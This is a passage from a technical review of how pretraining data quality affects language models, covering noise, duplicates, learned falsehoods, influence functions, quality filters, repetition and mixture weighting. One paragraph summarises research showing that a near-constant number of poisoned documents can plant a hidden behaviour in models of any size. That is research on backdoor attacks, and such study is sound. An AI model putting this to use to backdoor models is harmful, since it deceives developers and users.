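- Deeper models failed much more often, but wider ones only slightly more often. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when just 5% of the tokens were noise.

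Zhang and colleagues argue that Ru and colleagues saw no failures because they drew their noise from the full vocabulary. Real noise often uses only a small part of it. A hash code, for example, contains only digits and a few letters. Most noise experiments also use small models, which are the least likely to fail, so their results may understate the risk to large training runs.

Even when training stays stable, the loss may not reflect all of the harm. Ru and colleagues made noise easier to learn by drawing it from a narrow range of token IDs. The model trained with this noise had a lower loss on clean text than one trained with ordinary random noise. But a linear classifier trained on its internal features averaged 69.8% accuracy across four tasks, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on clean text. The difference disappeared with a slightly larger classifier, so this is weak evidence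 of lasting damage.

Peng and Jin studied errors that resemble real text by training translation and summarisation models on data in which half of the answers came from a partly trained model. The loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the smaller rise in summarisation to its longer source texts, which contain more information about the answer, though the two tasks differ in other ways too. In ordinary pretraining, a wrong token is both a bad target and bad context for the tokens that follow. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports that random replacements did about three times as much damage to GPT-2 as replacements sampled from a model.

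Some exposure to faulty text is useful. An earlier study in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then tested how well they continued sequences that contained mistakes. Models trained only on clean sequences continued correctly about 30% of the time. Models trained on data with errors did so 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, even when only a tenth of the training data was faulty. They had learned both to keep making errors and to return to correct grammar, and they returned to correct grammar when the sampling settings favoured likely tokens. People make typing errors in prompts, so a model that has never seen one is at a disadvantage.

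### Repeated text

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four well-known datasets for copies. In C4, a cleaned web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, 3% of documents were near-duplicates, and 7% of tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. In the news dataset, 13.6% of documents were near-duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4. Much of the repeated text was machine-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in details like places and dates.

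Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated passages. They had each model generate 100,000 texts with no prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one epoch, that share was 1.9% for the original corpus, 0.19% without near-duplicates and 0.14% without repeated passages. When they prompted the first model with the opening of a duplicated document, it reproduced the rest more than 40% of the time.

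Removing copies did little harm on ordinary measures. The three models predicted unique web text about equally well, although the deduplicated corpora were smaller, and removing repeated passages improved the large model's predictions on Wikipedia. The deduplicated models did worse on test documents that had copies in the original training set, but this is hardly a defect, since the other model had been trained on those copies. An ordinary test set can therefore reward memorisation. In C4, 4.6% of test documents had a near-duplicate in the training data, and in the news collection 14.4% did.

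Deduplication has risks. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete a text's attribution but leave the text itself. Some text, such as a famous quotation, is also useful for a model to memorise.

The harm that repeated text does to the rest of a model's learning depends on how much text is repeated and how often. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were repeats. They kept the repeated share at 10% but varied the size of the subset that filled it, for example showing 1% of the data 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. Repeating a large subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one very many times. The harm was greatest in between. Showing 0.1% of the data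 100 times raised the loss of a model with 800 million parameters nearly to that of a model with 340 million.

The damage peaked at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning it had memorised that text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized subset is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity. Copying suffered most, which they tested with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted eleven times in a row. A good model should find this easy after the first copy or two. When 3% of the training tokens came from text repeated the most damaging number of times, models did only as well on this test as models a third of their size, while their general loss rose only as much as if they were 15% smaller. The network's induction heads, the parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and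 copy what followed it, also deteriorated more than the rise in general loss would lead one to expect.

Because every model in that study saw 100 billion tokens, the small ones trained for far longer than usual and the large ones for too short a time. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the design in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* with training lengths matched to model size, and again found that the harm peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. At the peak, the loss was between 1% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. These differences matter because large models need much more computation to reduce loss even slightly. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst setting gave the same loss as a run without repeats that used only 67% of the computation. For the smallest, with 34 million, the figure was 81%.

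The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Extending the fitted curve to a model with 7 billion parameters gives about eight repeats, but such a model is 20 times the size of the largest one tested, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the curve for exact predictions at large scale. They also found a similar peak in a linear regression with copied examples and too few input variables. This suggests that the problem comes from fitting a limited model to an uneven sample, rather than from anything specific to language models.

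These results explain why junk about 1,000 people did no harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. The junk was an extreme case of a tiny subset repeated very many times, which a model can memorise using little of its capacity. Repeating good text on purpose does the same kind of harm as repeating junk. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that this harm grows faster than the number of repeats and is greater for larger models.

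### When is a text a copy?

Removing exact copies leaves many texts that differ by only a few words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that one in ten of the sequences with 32 exact copies also had more than 32 slightly altered copies. This may be one reason why models trained on deduplicated data still memorise some text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that such models memorise less, but noted that no practical method finds every copy.

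Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that what counts as a copy also depends on the model. For each of 1,000 web documents, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on the document would change the model's parameters. They compared it with the gradient for a Chinese, French or German translation. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were consistently more alike, so a translation partly repeated what the model had already learned from the original.

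Kazdan and colleagues put this into a formula for the number of independent documents that a corpus is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings they express, and ρ is the share of the training signal that two versions of the same meaning have in common. If 100 million documents express 10 million meanings, they are worth 50 million independent documents when ρ is 0.1, but only 17 million when ρ is 0.5. The same corpus is therefore worth less to a more capable model, because ρ is higher for that model.

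Large corpora also contain more of these overlaps. Kazdan and colleagues mapped about 190 million educational web documents to points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. In samples of more than 10 million documents, the distances shrank much faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus written entirely by AI, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. Training models large enough to show the effect on final performance was beyond their budget, so they trained small models on exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case. In these tests too, a limited supply of unique text hurt larger models more.

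However, repetition in different words helps models learn facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored slightly more when trained on 1,000 different wordings of a person's biography than when trained on one wording 1,000 times. Varied wording made a larger difference to whether models could use the facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments, models trained on a single wording could recite the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, even after further training on questions and answers. A deduplication method that removed every paraphrase would remove some of the exposures that models need to learn facts.

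### How models learn false statements

Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for predicting its training text, with no separate reward for truth. The model still often answers correctly when its sources disagree, and one explanation is that the wrong sources also disagree with each other. Suppose half of the pages about a battle give the right year, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the right year and 5% to each wrong year, so the right year is its top answer. If all the mistaken pages give the same wrong year, the two answers tie.

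In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models have any preference for the truth beyond matching the frequencies in their training data. He wrote 5,000 mathematical problems and put each into the corpus twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another all errors in a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then compared the probability a model gave to the correct answer with the total it gave to every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer exactly 50% of the combined probability.

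When the errors in the corpus were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability. Smaller models gave it less than 50%, partly because they put probability on answers that never appeared in the corpus. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer got 48.8%, or 49.3% when both answers were equally long, so the model had essentially no preference. The usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, would have given the 86-million-parameter model a score of 87% on random errors. Most of that apparent preference for truth arose because the wrong answers split the remaining probability between them.

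The problem persisted in larger models. Krestnikov tested models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters, and the correct answer's share fell from 55% when the errors had no learnable pattern to 43% when they did. In one exception, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a 56% share when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Even so, the experiments suggest that a widespread misconception will do more harm than the same number of careless mistakes, and that collecting more text from the same sources will not remove it.

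*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that even a model trained on error-free text should give some false answers. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, and a single mention does little to distinguish the true date from other plausible ones. Removing false statements therefore prevents only some false answers, and heavy filtering could cause others if it leaves fewer mentions of rare facts.

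### Measuring unequal influence

These experiments add a defect and retrain the model, which is too expensive to do for every document in a corpus. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. If f is some behaviour of the trained model, such as the log probability of a certain reply, and wᵢ is the loss weight on training text i, then a small increase in that weight changes f in proportion to

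$$-\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on text i. The matrix H measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter change larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. Because a text's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, the estimate can also be split into a contribution from each token.

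For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it well enough to analyse models of that size. They found that influence was sparse, and that the influential texts were related to the model's output more abstractly in larger models than in small ones. When a training text contained the key phrases in the opposite order, its influence fell almost to zero. A fact in the corpus can therefore do little to help a model answer a question that presents the parts of that fact in reverse order.

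Later work casts doubt on such estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. Two of the causes were errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty about whether training had converged. The third, which is harder to fix, is that a change in a model's parameters does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. A developer who set loss weights from these estimates could easily favour the wrong texts.

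Direct experiments give firmer evidence that a few documents can have an outsized effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on corpora containing a small number of harmful documents written to plant a hidden behaviour. They found that the number of documents required stayed nearly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest corpus, at 260 billion tokens, was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus.

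Under equal weighting, the poisoned documents' share of the loss fell by a similar factor, but the poisoning still worked. The two-source example suggests a reason. If a document contains contexts that occur nowhere else, clean text has no competing continuations for them, so adding more of it does little to dilute what the model learns in those contexts.

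## How much is gained by choosing documents for quality?

The experiments with noise and copies changed one defect at a time, but a raw crawl mixes every kind of defect with good text. Developers can also use very little computation to judge each page. Researchers compare selection methods by training the same model on the pages each method keeps. For small models, good selection can improve results as much as a roughly tenfold increase in computation. The benefit shrinks when a training run is long enough to use up the selected pages, and it can eventually become a disadvantage.

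### From raw crawl to training set

A typical pipeline has four steps: text extraction, rules, a quality classifier and a threshold. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied all four to 240 trillion tokens of web text, everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. Their benchmark is called DCLM, and the resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original.

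A web page arrives as HTML, in which the article sits among menus, adverts and cookie notices. A program called an extractor picks out the text. Li and colleagues compared extractors by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on their output. They scored the models on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. Models trained on text from the extractors resiliparse and trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5, while those trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times as fast as trafilatura. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) adds that the best extractor depends on the type of content, and that running several in parallel recovers substantially more text.

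The next rules concern a page's surface features. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied some of DCLM's rules separately to a sample of DCLM's pool. Requiring pages to be in English left 28.2% of the tokens. A rule against repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases left 45.3%, and requiring at least two common words such as "the" or "with" left 50.4%. The full set of rules left 13%. Removing copies and applying the quality classifier then reduced the sample to 2.1% of the original tokens.

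Such rules take almost no compute to run, but they also remove good pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes another large web corpus, reports that the rules removed so much high-quality text that the corpus's developers stopped applying them to pages their classifiers rated highly.

### What the classifier learns to recognise

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple program that scores a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages that had passed the rules. The other half, the positive examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page scores well if its wording looks more like a helpful explanation than like an average web page. Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring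 10%.

This score is closely related to the importance weights of statistical theory. If a classifier has seen equal numbers of positive examples and web pages, and s(x) is its well-calibrated probability that page x is a positive example, then

$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{positive}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

A page with a score of 0.9 is nine times as probable among the positive examples as on the web, so importance weighting would give it a weight of 9. A threshold instead sets every weight above a cutoff to 1 and the rest to 0. The choice of positive examples therefore sets the target distribution.

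FineWeb-Edu, another corpus from 2024, selects pages for educational value instead. A large language model graded a sample of pages, and a small model trained to predict those grades scored the rest. The corpus has 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in FineWeb, the collection it comes from. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating the procedure for a Japanese model, using Qwen3-32B as the grader in place of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and training a small BERT-based model on the new grades.

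### DCLM's controlled comparison

Before DCLM, researchers often compared corpora using models that also differed in architecture, training settings or computation. Li and colleagues fixed all of these and changed only the data. Their benchmark has five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. With 1.4 billion parameters, the methods for choosing pages compared as follows:

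| Method | Score on the 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Rules and removal of copies only | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on a neural network's summary of the page | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keep pages on which a small language model has few plausible next words | 29.2 |
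| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier beat methods that need far more computation per page, but the result depended heavily on the positive examples used to train it. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the instruction data and Reddit explanations gave a score of 41.0, Wikipedia gave 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit gave 37.5. RefinedWeb, a corpus made with rules and deduplication alone, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so using a classifier trained on Wikipedia seems to have been worse than using none. Keeping more pages also lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Li and colleagues could not repeat enough runs with different random seeds to say how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

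The gain was larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%. After about 280 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Leaked exam questions do not explain the result, because removing text that overlapped with MMLU raised the score slightly in a separate test, from 51.8% to 52.7%. A longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens reached 63.7%, compared with 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computation. The longer run also included mathematics and program code, so selecting web pages was not the only thing that helped.

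### Selecting text that predicts ability

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both start from a person's idea of what good text looks like. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Predictive Data Selection* with a method called PreSelect. They started from the observation that models with lower loss on some texts also do better on benchmarks, while loss on other texts is only weakly related to ability. They hypothesized that the texts whose losses predict ability are also the best to learn from.

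To score a document d, they number N existing models from the worst to the best on a set of benchmarks and compute each model's loss per character on the document, C₁ to C_N. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the better model has the lower loss:

$$S(d) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\{C_i > C_j\}$$

Six models form 15 pairs. A document scores 0.8 if the models' losses on it rank 12 of the pairs correctly, and about 0.5 if the losses are unrelated to ability. Shum and colleagues computed this score for 900,000 documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most frequent web domains, using six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They then trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents and as many of the lowest-scoring ones, to score the rest of the corpus with little compute.

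In one test, PreSelect selected 30 billion tokens from text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. Models with one billion parameters trained on these tokens averaged 3.1 percentage points more across 15 benchmarks than models trained on 30 billion random tokens. They also outperformed a model trained on 300 billion unselected tokens, which took ten times as much computation. On a smaller set of tasks, PreSelect beat DCLM's classifier by more than two points.

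The method still relies on human judgement, now in the choice of benchmarks and models. When Shum and colleagues used models from several different families, the selected data did no better than random data. They blame this on differences in how the models respond to prompts, which make the benchmark rankings unreliable. Within a single family, the ranking probably largely reflects model size, so the score may favour text that large models predict better than small ones do.

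### Six years of data and six years of models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better corpora with the gains from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and a public corpus. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora start with OpenWebText, which collects pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

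With 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency, meaning that a model trained on the newest corpus needed a twelfth of the computation to match the score of one trained on the oldest. Better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding separate effects for the corpus and the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they would amount to about a 44-fold gain.

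These numbers come from very small models. The compute budget is half that of DCLM's smallest scale, and Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest pretraining runs, 50 million times as much. The ten benchmarks are relatively easy and mostly multiple-choice, and Patel and Han found their scores noisier than the loss. The comparison also includes the effects of broader crawling and better extraction, not just selection.

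Patel and Han themselves expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn both useful text and junk. They also point out that an efficiency figure undervalues model research, because much of it went into making very large training runs possible. Another reason for caution is that runs this small rarely run out of text. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs can train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. That is less text than even the 2019 corpus contains, so a strict filter does not leave such a run short of data.

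### When the good text runs out

The same limitation applies to DCLM. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of corpora on small models predicted the ranking on large ones, with correlations of about 0.9. But at all five scales, their pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on. A filter that keeps 2% of the pool therefore leaves enough tokens for roughly one pass at each scale, so the comparison never tests a case where a strict filter leaves too little data.

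Large developers do reach that point. Removing near-copies from all of DCLM-Baseline would leave about one trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. To match that token count using only this text, a developer would have to train on it about 15 times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

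$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the number of new tokens that would be equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15, which means that each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. A few passes are therefore almost as good as new text. The largest model tested had a final loss only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion. But repetition can never make a text worth more than 16 times its size in new tokens. For the developer who repeats one trillion tokens 15 times, the formula gives a D′ of about 10 trillion.

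Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent text and a separate, much larger mixed set in which the average token is worth half as much. For each training budget, the table compares repeating the excellent set with using the mixed set once. Values are in billions of new, excellent tokens.

| Training tokens | Passes through the good set | Value of the good set, repeated | Value of the mixed set, seen once |
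|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 billion | 4 | 372 | 200 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 777 | 500 |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 1,489 | 2,000 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 1,598 | 5,000 |

The mixed set becomes the better choice after about 26 passes, or 2.65 trillion tokens. Combining the two is better still for long runs. The developer should repeat the good text about ten times, until another repetition is worth only half as much as new text, and spend the rest of the budget on the mixed set. With four trillion tokens, this gives a value of about 2,280 billion, more than either set alone.

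The crossover depends heavily on the value of the mixed text. If a mixed token were worth only a tenth of a good one, roughly the ratio in Shum and colleagues' experiment, the good set would stay ahead for about 160 passes. But the formula is unreliable at that many passes, because it assumes that extra passes can become useless but not harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through training in some runs, including those with 44 passes.

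### Filters that depend on the size of the run

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the crossover from filtered to unfiltered data with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The dataset was 128 million image–caption pairs from the web, and a popular filter kept the best 10%. When training covered 128 million examples, the filter improved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, when each selected pair had been used some 35 times, the unfiltered pairs gave better results. The best share to keep also rose with the training budget, from the top 10% to 20% at 32 million examples to the top 40% at 640 million.

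Goyal and colleagues wanted to predict the best threshold without trying them all, so they sorted the data into quality bands. For each band, they estimated its initial usefulness and the number of repetitions after which that usefulness halves. They could then predict how well any combination of bands would work at a given budget. CLIP compares each example with the others in its batch, so the exact crossover may not hold for language models.

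Mohri and colleagues ran the corresponding test on text and went further by removing the filter entirely. They compared 670 million random tokens from DCLM's pool with five filtered versions of the same sample. They trained models of several sizes for up to 100 billion tokens and measured the loss on three other corpora (C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts). With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on the more loosely filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

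Unfiltered data took longer to overtake filtered data when the pool was larger. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the version trained on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. Extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the largest estimated pretraining run. Even if the extrapolation holds, it gives no reason to stop filtering now, and Mohri and colleagues expect filters to remain useful wherever computation is scarce.

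They explain this by arguing that low-quality pages are mostly a covariate shift, which a large enough model can absorb. To check this, they added documents with the words in random order, totaling twice the size of the original sample. The larger models still improved, presumably because a shuffled page about France still places "Paris" near "France". They got worse only at predicting a document's opening tokens, where a model can't yet tell whether the rest is in order. Wrong facts in normal prose would be more harmful, but for four subjects from MMLU, Mohri and colleagues found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

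Two things could make the unfiltered crawl look better in this study than it would in practice. First, a small random sample contains far fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and repeated text measurably wastes computation. Second, Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, while DCLM's ranking used benchmarks. They cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which quality classifiers improved benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text, so benchmarks favour classifiers more than loss does.

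Strict selection also gave better benchmark results in German, where good text is scarcer. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared training on a small, information-dense subset, repeated many times, with training on new random text. The repeated subset still gave clearly better results well beyond four passes, and doubling the number of passes did no visible harm. A schedule that began with varied text and moved to the dense subset came close to these results but never matched them.

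*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do. In its experiments, training once on unfiltered text worked better than training many times on strictly filtered text, but an intermediate filter with some repetition was probably better than either.

The question underlying these disagreements is whether selection changes what a model can ultimately learn or only how fast it learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, show that selection can improve the final result only when the training and target objectives differ. When the objectives are the same, selection can only speed up learning. They propose that developers train a model on the uncurated data and compare its loss there with its loss on the target before paying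 for an expensive filter. A clear gap suggests that selection could improve the final result. A developer who wants a general model of the web has little to gain from selection in the long run, while one who wants correct answers to exam questions may gain a lot.

### Repeating the best pages more often

A threshold gives a page just above the line the same weight as the best page in the corpus. The arithmetic of repetition supports a gradual scale instead. A developer should repeat the best text about three times before turning to the next quality band if new text from that band is worth 80% as much, and about ten times if it is worth only half as much.

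Olmo 3's developers used a version of this approach that they called "quality-aware upsampling". They dropped the lowest-scoring web pages and sampled the rest at rates that rose with the quality score. The weights of Olmo 3's web pages therefore vary widely around their average of 0.55. For example, a scheme that gave the bottom half of the tokens a weight of 0, the next 40% a weight of ½ and the top tenth a weight of 3.5 would have the same average.

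*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to build language models, samples from 25.25 trillion tokens in 152 public datasets. After removing copies and benchmark answers, the team sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then uses about a thousand small proxy runs to decide how often to sample each of the 200 combinations. Held argues that some documents are worth repeating many times, but that lower-quality ones remain useful because a model will encounter messy text when people use it.

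*Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that models trained on the high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than models trained on DCLM's corpus. Models trained on all of Nemotron-CC, with no extra weight on the better documents, only matched those trained on DCLM, but the full corpus has four times as many unique tokens as DCLM's. A short run would benefit more from the high-quality part, while a run of 15 trillion tokens, the kind the corpus was meant for, might need the full corpus.

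### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Quality filters either keep a page as it is or discard it, but many rejected pages contain useful information in bad prose. *Youtu-VL 2.0* points out that rare facts are concentrated in the obscure pages that these filters tend to discard. It used a language model to rewrite rejected pages in various styles while preserving their content, which produced 500 billion tokens of clean text.

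NVIDIA rewrites pages at both ends of the quality scale. For low-quality pages, it prompts a language model to restate the useful information in the style of Wikipedia, which can recover facts that a filter would have removed. For high-quality pages, the model rephrases or condenses the text to produce additional tokens. This adds little new information, but the new wordings help a model trained on the corpus to use facts it already contains, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their biographies.

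*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces the extractor and the filters with a single language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and written instructions describing useful training data, and either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same crawled pages, this method, GC-LLM, produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

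Liang compared the resulting corpora by training models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on them. Liang scored the models in bits per byte, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the test text in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows fair comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. Across two sets of tests, the models trained on GC-LLM's text had fewer bits per byte than those trained on either of the other corpora, by up to 12.9%.

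Running a large language model over every page of the web would be very expensive, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. The cascade matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions about which pages to keep. It also lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger sizes. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

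GC-LLM's greater yield matters most for long training runs. A run long enough to use all of GC-LLM's tokens once would go through DCLM's tokens from the same pages about 13.5 times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those repeated tokens would be worth about 30% less than the same number of new ones, even if the two corpora were equally good.

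## Is raising a source's loss weight the same as showing it more often?

After filtering or rewriting their pages, developers still have to decide how much each source should contribute to training. They usually set this through the sampling rate, so a source with a 20% share supplies one training token in five. They can also multiply the source's loss. A weight of 4 has the same effect on the loss formula as four copies of the source, but during training the two methods differ in how noisy the updates are and in how much of each source the model is trained on.

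### Choosing shares by excess loss

The makers of The Pile set the shares of its 22 sources by rules of thumb. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced these with shares calculated from two small training runs:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default shares.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size, and keep raising the weight of any source on which its loss is far above the reference model's.
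3. Average those weights over the whole proxy run and use them as sampling rates for the large model.

The gap between the two models' losses is the excess loss. Random characters are hard for both models and boilerplate is easy for both, so neither has much excess loss. It is highest for text that the reference model has learned to predict and the proxy has not. The proxy run pursues a minimax objective:

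$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \left[\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{x \in D_i} \big(\ell_\theta(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\right]$$

Here D_i is the text of source i, T_i is its number of tokens, and the weights α_i add up to 1. Training adjusts the proxy's parameters θ to reduce the sum and the weights to increase it. Fully maximizing the sum over the weights would put all the weight on the source with the highest excess loss. The algorithm moves more gradually, multiplying each weight by e raised to the source's excess loss and then rescaling. If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their weights become 60% and 40% after one step. The proxy then learns the first source faster, which reduces that source's excess loss and slows the rise of its weight.

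On The Pile, this procedure raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new shares scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five tasks than one trained with the default shares. It reached the other model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs used 8% as much computation as the large one.

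The large model predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those it saw less often. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable sources need few examples, that a model can learn little from very unpredictable ones, and that training on the sources in between helps it predict the rest. The shares are less certain than the gain. When the proxy model had one billion parameters, the share of OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, rose most, rather than that of general web pages. Xie and colleagues think several very different mixtures may work about equally well.

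DoReMi also relies on this equivalence. It trains a proxy model on every source equally often, multiplying each source's loss by a weight. It then uses the same weights as sampling rates for the large model.

### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used regression to choose each source's share of the training data. They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile and trained a model with one million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture. They then fitted a regression that uses the 17 shares to predict a model's loss on held-out web pages. Predicting the loss for a million untried mixtures takes less than ten seconds of computing time. To reduce the effect of prediction errors, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to train the large model.

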